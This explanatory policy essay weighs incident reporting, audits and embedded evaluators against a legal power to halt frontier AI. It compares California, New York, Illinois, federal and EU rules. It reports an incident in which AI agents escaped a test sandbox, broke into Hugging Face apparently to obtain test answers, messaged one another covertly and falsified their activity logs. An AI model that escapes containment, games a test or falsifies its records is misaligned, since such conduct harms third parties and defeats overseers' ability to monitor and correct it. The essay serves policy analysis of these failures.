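# Monitoring without the power to halt: can reporting, audits and incident disclosure replace a pause on frontier AI?

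## What the bargain is, and the steps between seeing a danger and stopping it

Frontier AI regulation covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. In the United States, existing state laws require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and federal proposals would add outside audits. Few of these rules let an official make a company stop. Legislators, companies and safety advocates disagree about how much that matters. Some think a government that can see what a developer is doing doesn't need the power to halt it, others think it does, and some campaigners believe only a general halt to development would be enough.

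### The basic terms

Restaurant regulation has an example of each of the main tools. Monitoring requires a business to let others see what it does, as when a restaurant posts its health inspection grade in the window. A stop power is legal authority to order a suspension, such as an inspector's authority to close a kitchen that has rats. A pause is a halt that lasts for a set time or until set conditions are met, and it can cover many businesses at once. For example, when a water main bursts, every restaurant in the district stays closed until the water tests clean. Pre-approval forbids an activity until an authority has allowed it, as when a restaurant needs a permit before it can serve its first meal.

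For frontier AI, monitoring means disclosure, incident reports and audits. It sometimes includes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. A stop power could cover training, release and internal use, which is the developer's own use of a model, released or not. A pause would halt the development of new capabilities at one company, in one country or in several. Pre-approval would usually be a licence to train or release a model. A monitoring-only regime requires developers to disclose, report or submit to audit, but gives no official the power to halt development or release.

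The restaurant comparison makes monitoring without the power to halt look more effective than it is. A bad grade drives away customers, but the owner also knows that the department that issued it can close the restaurant. Without that power, the grade could influence the owner only through customers, insurers and embarrassment.

### The five steps of a halt

There are five steps between the first sign of danger and a halt: notice, report, judge, order and carry out. Suppose a model, partway through training, has switched off the software that records its actions. Noticing this takes a second record and someone to read it. The engineers who notice have to report it to people who can act, inside or outside the company. Someone then has to judge whether it is a bug or a reason to stop, which requires a trigger, meaning a finding or event that obliges or allows someone to stop. Someone with authority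 has to order the halt. The company then has to end the training run, shut down any copies already working on internal projects, and show that it has done so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is a good test of how many of these steps a monitoring-only regime can cover. It helps with noticing danger because it requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess their models for catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. It covers the reporting step in full by requiring developers to report each critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

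The law partly covers the step of judging the danger. The office must review the incident reports, but the reporting provisions set no level of danger at which it must make a decision. Each developer sets the thresholds that matter in its own framework. The company also remains responsible for ordering a halt and carrying it out.

SB 53 can still turn a voluntary promise to stop into a legal duty, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. A company that promises to stop at a certain threshold and then carries on has broken the law and risks a civil penalty. This is the closest the statute comes to a trigger for stopping, but the developer decides whether to make the promise. It may also rewrite the framework later, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

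### From a shutdown requirement to a disclosure law

In the bargain behind laws of this type, developers accept visibility into their work, and legislators give up licensing, pre-approval and the power to order a halt. Sometimes legislators also offer preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, so that developers answer to one rulebook instead of several. These terms took shape over two years of failed and rewritten bills, not in a single negotiation. California is the clearest example because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, carried both the bill that failed and the one that passed.

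Wiener's earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered all five steps to some extent. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to test for "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill set a legal standard for the judging step by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For the carrying-out step, each developer would have had to be able, before training began, to enact a "full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for the machines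 they rented to customers.

Ordering a halt was the weak step even here. Developers would have had a shutdown switch, but they would have written the conditions for using it into their own safety protocols. No official could have forced a shutdown without a court, so an Attorney General who wanted one against a company's will would have had to sue for an injunction.

Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not object to the shutdown requirement in the message. Rather oddly,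 the law he signed exactly a year later still targets the largest models, the feature he had criticised. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, but drops the shutdown capability, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the compulsory audits.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, which called SB 53 the legislature's "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The law firm Fisher Phillips said the report emphasised evidence-building and standardised disclosure over prescriptive controls. Legislators cited the report in the findings of SB 53 and stated their intent "to create more transparency", but conceded that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. They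 also barred California's cities and counties from making their own catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers, a local version of the preemption that Congress would later take up.

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 took the same approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits SB 53 with inspiring both states' frameworks.

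### Preemption as a bargaining chip

In Washington, the bargain came to involve larger concessions from both sides. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Allison Mollenkamp of Roll Call noted that this idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. Opponents called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" in a statement that appears in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

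Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, Victoria Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than SB 53. It would require annual audits, make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike California's trade, this one restores a narrow power to stop a model.

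Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. The wording on auditing appears wide enough to cover any state rule that makes certification or "other approval" a condition of training or release, so a state could not easily switch to requiring pre-approval instead. Section 9 covers less ground than the June draft's preemption, but it has no expiry date, while the draft's would have lasted three years. The attraction for developers is what a supporter, quoted in the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises as "a single, clear national standard to build on".

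Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and as of early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act is not law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

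### Why accept visibility in place of control

Defenders of the exchange start from uncertainty about AI. Ziosi and co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave the public open to serious harm if they wait. They present SB 53 as easing the dilemma because it generates evidence that later rules can use. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and co-authors trace this "trust but verify" approach to the California expert report.

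The argument is strongest at the judging step. A power to halt models works only as well as its trigger, and a legislature writing a trigger today has to guess which measurement will signal danger in two years. Training compute, the measure in SB 1047, is fairly easy to count but is only a rough proxy for danger. An official with a bad trigger will halt harmless models or miss harmful ones, and quite possibly both. A few years of incident reports and test results would not settle where to set the threshold, but they would give the drafters of the next law some evidence to work from.

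A mistaken halt also usually does more harm than a useless reporting duty, which only wastes some of the developers' staff time. A halt can idle a training run worth more than $100 million, delay products that would have benefited people, and let competitors beyond the law's reach catch up. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of SB 1047, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", a prediction that nobody can now test. For the most serious dangers, though, failing to halt can be the worse mistake. An official can lift a mistaken halt the following month, but failing to halt may lead to harm that nobody can reverse, such as the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

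Political feasibility matters too, since SB 1047 passed both houses but was vetoed and binds no one. After the veto, the Office of Senator Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. By that standard SB 53 is a clear gain, because it protects employees who report dangers and forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Disclosing incidents may also create demand for stricter rules. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, sought in August 2026 to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An evidence-first approach predicts roughly this sequence, in which an incident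 comes to light and a legislator asks for a stricter rule, but the rule has not yet been adopted.

### The charge that weak rules legitimise business as usual

This defence relies heavily on the expectation that stronger rules will follow. Ziosi and co-authors acknowledge this, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, expected the opposite. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they warned that weak regulation would legitimise the industry's behaviour and let business as usual continue. They most feared a federal law that would set baseline disclosure requirements and bar states from imposing stricter ones.

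Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls for bans grew, several technology companies went from resisting regulation to claiming to support it. Washington state eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and stakeholder engagement, although many advocates had wanted to ban police use. Brennan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047. They call disclosure necessary and urgent, but far from enough.

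The precedent fits California poorly. A weak law can crowd out a strong one only if the strong one had some chance of passing, and the governor vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed. The charge is much harder to answer when it is made against preemption. If disclosure is worth having because legislators learn from it what to do next, a clause that bars state legislatures from acting on what they learn removes a good part of its value, and the states are where frontier safety laws have actually passed. Brennan and colleagues were writing in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and emergency orders, offers more than the bare disclosure law they had in mind. Still, if Congress got the reporting or auditing rules wrong, only Congress could fix them.

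### Three questions to keep apart

People on both sides of this dispute tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether monitoring reveals danger, which depends on what developers must report, what they may withhold, and what outsiders can find for themselves. The second is whether monitoring leads to a halt. A government can be well informed and still do nothing, so the evidence has to come from cases in which somebody learned of a danger and then stopped, with or without an order. The third is whether the halt comes in time. It does if the response time, from the first sign of danger until a halt takes effect, is shorter than the response window, from that same sign until a halt would come too late.

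A disclosure law might reveal a great deal and still fail because no one acts on the reports, or because the company acts a week after a stolen model has spread. Even an official with full authority to suspend a model can prevent harm only if someone notices the danger and the official acts in time.

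## What developers must report, and what stays out of sight

How much officials learn from an incident-reporting law depends first on which events the law counts as incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, counts four kinds of event. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt,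 but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the condition on weights, if a thief copied a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft to the state until it led to an injury. By then, the copies might be impossible to recover.

Illinois's definitions closely track those of California and New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from seven weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists the same four events in nearly the same words. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a wider consensus and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so more states may copy California's wording.

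The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, departs from the template by making unauthorised access to weights, loss of control and deception of the developer reportable even if nobody came to harm. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the state laws. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

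### Who has to notice, and when the clock starts

SB 53 does not specify how closely developers must monitor their models. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but they choose the method. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that reads few of its logs will discover few incidents that it has to report.

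New York requires developers to report incidents sooner than California does. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which were 15 days and a definite incident. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won a 72-hour deadline that also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final rewrite in March 2026 kept the 72-hour deadline. Illinois also chose 72 hours, and its May draft starts the clock when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. The reasonable-belief standard matters because a company can investigate for weeks before it is certain.

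In California and Illinois, developers have only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, but California's Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers.

### Four items and a filing cabinet

California requires only four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. New York requires the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A company could provide them all without describing the model's capabilities, whether the model is still running, or what anyone has done to contain it. An official deciding whether a halt is needed would want to know those things first. Reports under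 the EU code cover much more, including the chain of events, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause.

The California office may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 gives it no power to demand further documents or to question the engineers. The public cannot see the reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. It may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule does not require developers to send reports to California.

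The FRONTIER Act has some of the same weaknesses. It would require reports to include only the date, the reasons and any link to internal use, and leave other contents to later regulations. The Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports but have no subpoena power under the bill and no duty to pass them to the Secretary, who alone could suspend a model. The verifiers that the very largest developers must hire would, however, have to refer dangers to the Secretary. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself.

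| Rule | Events that count | Deadline | Required contents | Recipient | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from access to weights or loss of control; deception of the developer that shows higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, reasons, short statement, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
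| RAISE Act (New York) | Close to California's | 72 hours from an incident or a reasonable belief in one | Same four items | New office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois; details from the May draft) | Same four events as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, reasons, short statement | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027 |
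| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for cybersecurity breaches | Under the code: chain of events, harm, model involved, response, root cause | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duties in force; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
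| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Catastrophic harm; access to weights, loss of control or deception of the developer, with no injury needed | 72 hours | Date, reasons, any link to internal use; the rest left to regulations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Introduced 23 July; not law |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply their incident duties to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

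### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, and switched off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

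The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

- Around 26 May: An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert about the hacking test. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test does not have to stop.
- 5 July: After another alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They take it offline and add new restrictions, and testing resumes on 7 July.
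- 8 July: Agents in the resumed tests reach the public internet.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it down.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about agents' activity on the company's own systems.
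- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the test.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the incident to the public.
- 23–29 July: OpenAI reports all work with the research model's family shut down by 23 July, stops all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and finds and shuts down one leftover version on 29 July.
- Late August: OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, give fuller accounts.

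Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion and acted on it before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face ended it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models four days after that disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended. Its investigators were following up a 19 July alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own network when they found credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost.

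### Running the clocks

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force that July. If the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July to report it, until 4 August. The 72-hour deadlines in the New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act would have fallen on 23 July. The EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. However, the AI Act's duties concern models on the EU market, and it is doubtful that they cover a research model kept inside the company.

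All of these deadlines fall after 21 July, when anyone could read about the incident on OpenAI's website, and at least ten days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Shorter deadlines would not have helped the victim, because the reporting period began too late.

If a 72-hour deadline had run from the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day agents reached the internet and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. An official could have received it while the break-in was still preventable. But the takeover injured nobody, so the harm-based clauses that California, New York and Illinois share would not have covered it. It might have counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, though the bill is unclear on whether a model that is still on its developer's network has escaped the developer's control. Even if a report had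 been required, the official would have received only a few sentences from a company that believed it had fixed the problem.

### Whether anyone filed a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Snow was right about the harm-based clauses, since nobody was killed or injured and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion.

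The clause on deception is less clear. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the AGORA text is narrower and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and it calls the agents' actions unintended. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the only point still in dispute was whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That argument is plausible because SB 53 lists an autonomous cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe.

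OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that contact may not have included a report under SB 53. No SB 53 filing is public, and because filings are exempt from the records law, one could exist without the public knowing. KQED also points out that California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, but no law in force required OpenAI to disclose publicly that its models had carried out the break-in.

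### What officials did with what they knew

The state learned most of what it knew from the news. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported. Fifteen states demanded more information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of that demand, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. By OpenAI's account, the model was never meant for release, and a decent incident report would have prevented the mistake.

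California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. No court has yet ruled on either account.

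The dispute bears on a popular proposed remedy: giving whoever receives the reports the power to demand documents. Bonta already had subpoena power under other laws, and if the complaint is accurate, it produced little in the months before the suit. Such a power would still be worth adding to SB 53, because the office receiving the reports could ask follow-up questions in the first week without waiting for a lawsuit. But a company with good lawyers can delay its answers, making them of little use to an official deciding whether a test should be running today.

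The independent report also has gaps. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the site that this left open what OpenAI knew and when. An official would need that information to judge whether the company could be trusted to stop by itself next time.

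### Near misses

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face: the messages in May, the alert of 27 June and the server takeover. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its staff investigated both alerts, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, even after the second alert. An outside reader might also have missed their significance, but one who had seen similar reports from several companies would have had a better chance of recognising a pattern. Collecting reports in one place is supposed to give officials that advantage.

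There are reasonable arguments for not requiring companies to report near misses. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Models misbehave constantly in testing, often in trivial ways, and an office that received a report of every instance would soon stop reading them. A duty to report near misses could also lead companies to look less carefully for them. Aviation regulators address that problem by not punishing most crews who promptly report a near miss, and AI law could do something similar.

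The fear of a flood of reports looks exaggerated for serious cases, though. If the figure in California's complaint is right, a rule covering every loss of control in testing would have brought in about 80 reports from one of the largest developers, few enough for a small office to read. The present threshold errs much further toward too few reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

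Few people now defend the threshold as it stands. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen the law. Ziosi and co-authors, who broadly favour SB 53, write that California will have to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Newsom's office told critics that the law was designed to allow updates as threats change. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion.

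### Models that never leave the building

SB 53 requires the most detailed disclosures when a model is released. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. The research model behind most of the intrusion would never have needed such a report.

For models used internally, a large developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state therefore receives the company's conclusions about its internal models without the evidence behind them, and possibly long after the events concerned. A summary sent at the end of June would have missed the events of July, and the next might not have arrived until the end of September.

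This is a serious gap, because companies may monitor their internal models less closely than the ones they sell. OpenAI ran the July tests, which involved its most capable hacking agents, without the automatic review system it uses in its products. When it later ran that system over records of the incident, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. SB 53's framework duty covers internal use but lets the company choose which tools to use.

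### Employees as a second channel

Employees might report what a company does not, and SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who take certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

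The weak point in SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This may well exclude an engineer who maintains the test servers or a researcher who reads agents' logs for another purpose, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a breach of the law. SB 53's protections also don't cover disclosures to the press.

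A covered employee also needs one of two grounds. The first is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which again means mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That would have been a bold inference to draw in May from a few odd messages between agents. The second is a violation of SB 53. If the state is right that the incident was not reportable, not reporting it was not a violation, so an employee would have had to find some other breach, such as OpenAI's failure to follow its published framework. A narrow definition of an incident therefore limits what employees can safely reveal as well as what the company must report.

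Illinois adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but its May draft defines covered employees the same way. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, although the June draft it came from had a title on them. Under the bill, an employee could still report an incident to the Under Secretary as a member of the public, but it would not stop the company from firing that employee afterwards.

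## What auditors and embedded evaluators add

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public knows this because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative.

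Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but a company writing its own report can usually find defensible wording that suits it. In an audit, someone other than the developer chooses what to examine. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

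How much an audit adds depends on who appoints and pays the auditors, what they are allowed to see, which standard they apply, how much of what they find becomes public, and whether anyone must then act on it.

### Yearly audits, pre-release tests and embedded evaluators

A yearly compliance audit compares what a company has already done with what it promised in its safety framework. This can make a promise to stop more credible, because an outsider checks whether the company measured the dangers it said it would. But the auditor relies heavily on records the company made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. Even records made at the time can mislead, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of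 their own activity logs.

An evaluation before release tests what a particular model can do. METR's (2026) assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research amounted to an expert second opinion, mostly on Anthropic's own evidence. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own, but otherwise relied on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

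Embedded evaluators stay inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants them to report incidents, verify that developers keep their safety commitments, and assess both the finished models and how developers train them.

Only embedded evaluators would have had much chance of preventing the Hugging Face intrusion. A yearly auditor would probably have arrived months later. A pre-release evaluator might never have seen the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. An embedded evaluator could have read the alert of 27 June and asked why on-call staff had let the test continue, or learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of a server. But they might still have missed what these events meant.

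### What laws and pledges require

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on access to the results, how long companies keep them and what they publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law is not yet in force, so no audits have been done under it.

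California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire them, since SB 53 contains no such requirement. Under one new measure, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check developers' safety claims. Another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors and forbids anyone outside it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organisations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

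The FRONTIER Act's licensed independent verification organisations would have 72 hours to refer a serious danger they found to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. The state audit laws don't appear to give auditors such a direct route to an official with power to act. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the FRONTIER Act focuses only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

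The bill's auditing provisions have support from both industry and advocates of third-party verification. Fathom (2026), one of those advocates, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification, and a senior OpenAI executive endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But if Congress passed the bill, its preemption clause would probably displace the Illinois audits.

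The audits with the nearest deadline are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with external "auditors or evaluators". That wording could cover anything from a permanent team to a ten-day test, and a company could do the minimum without breaking any law.

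### METR at Anthropic

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, without waiting for other companies or for a law. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

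METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it cannot veto a finding. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Amodei has promised that the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR can tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

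The best evidence of how this works comes from a large assessment that METR began on 12 August, before Amodei's announcement, to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

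An official considering a halt would want to know this, and no incident report would have contained it. However, the public cannot verify much of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

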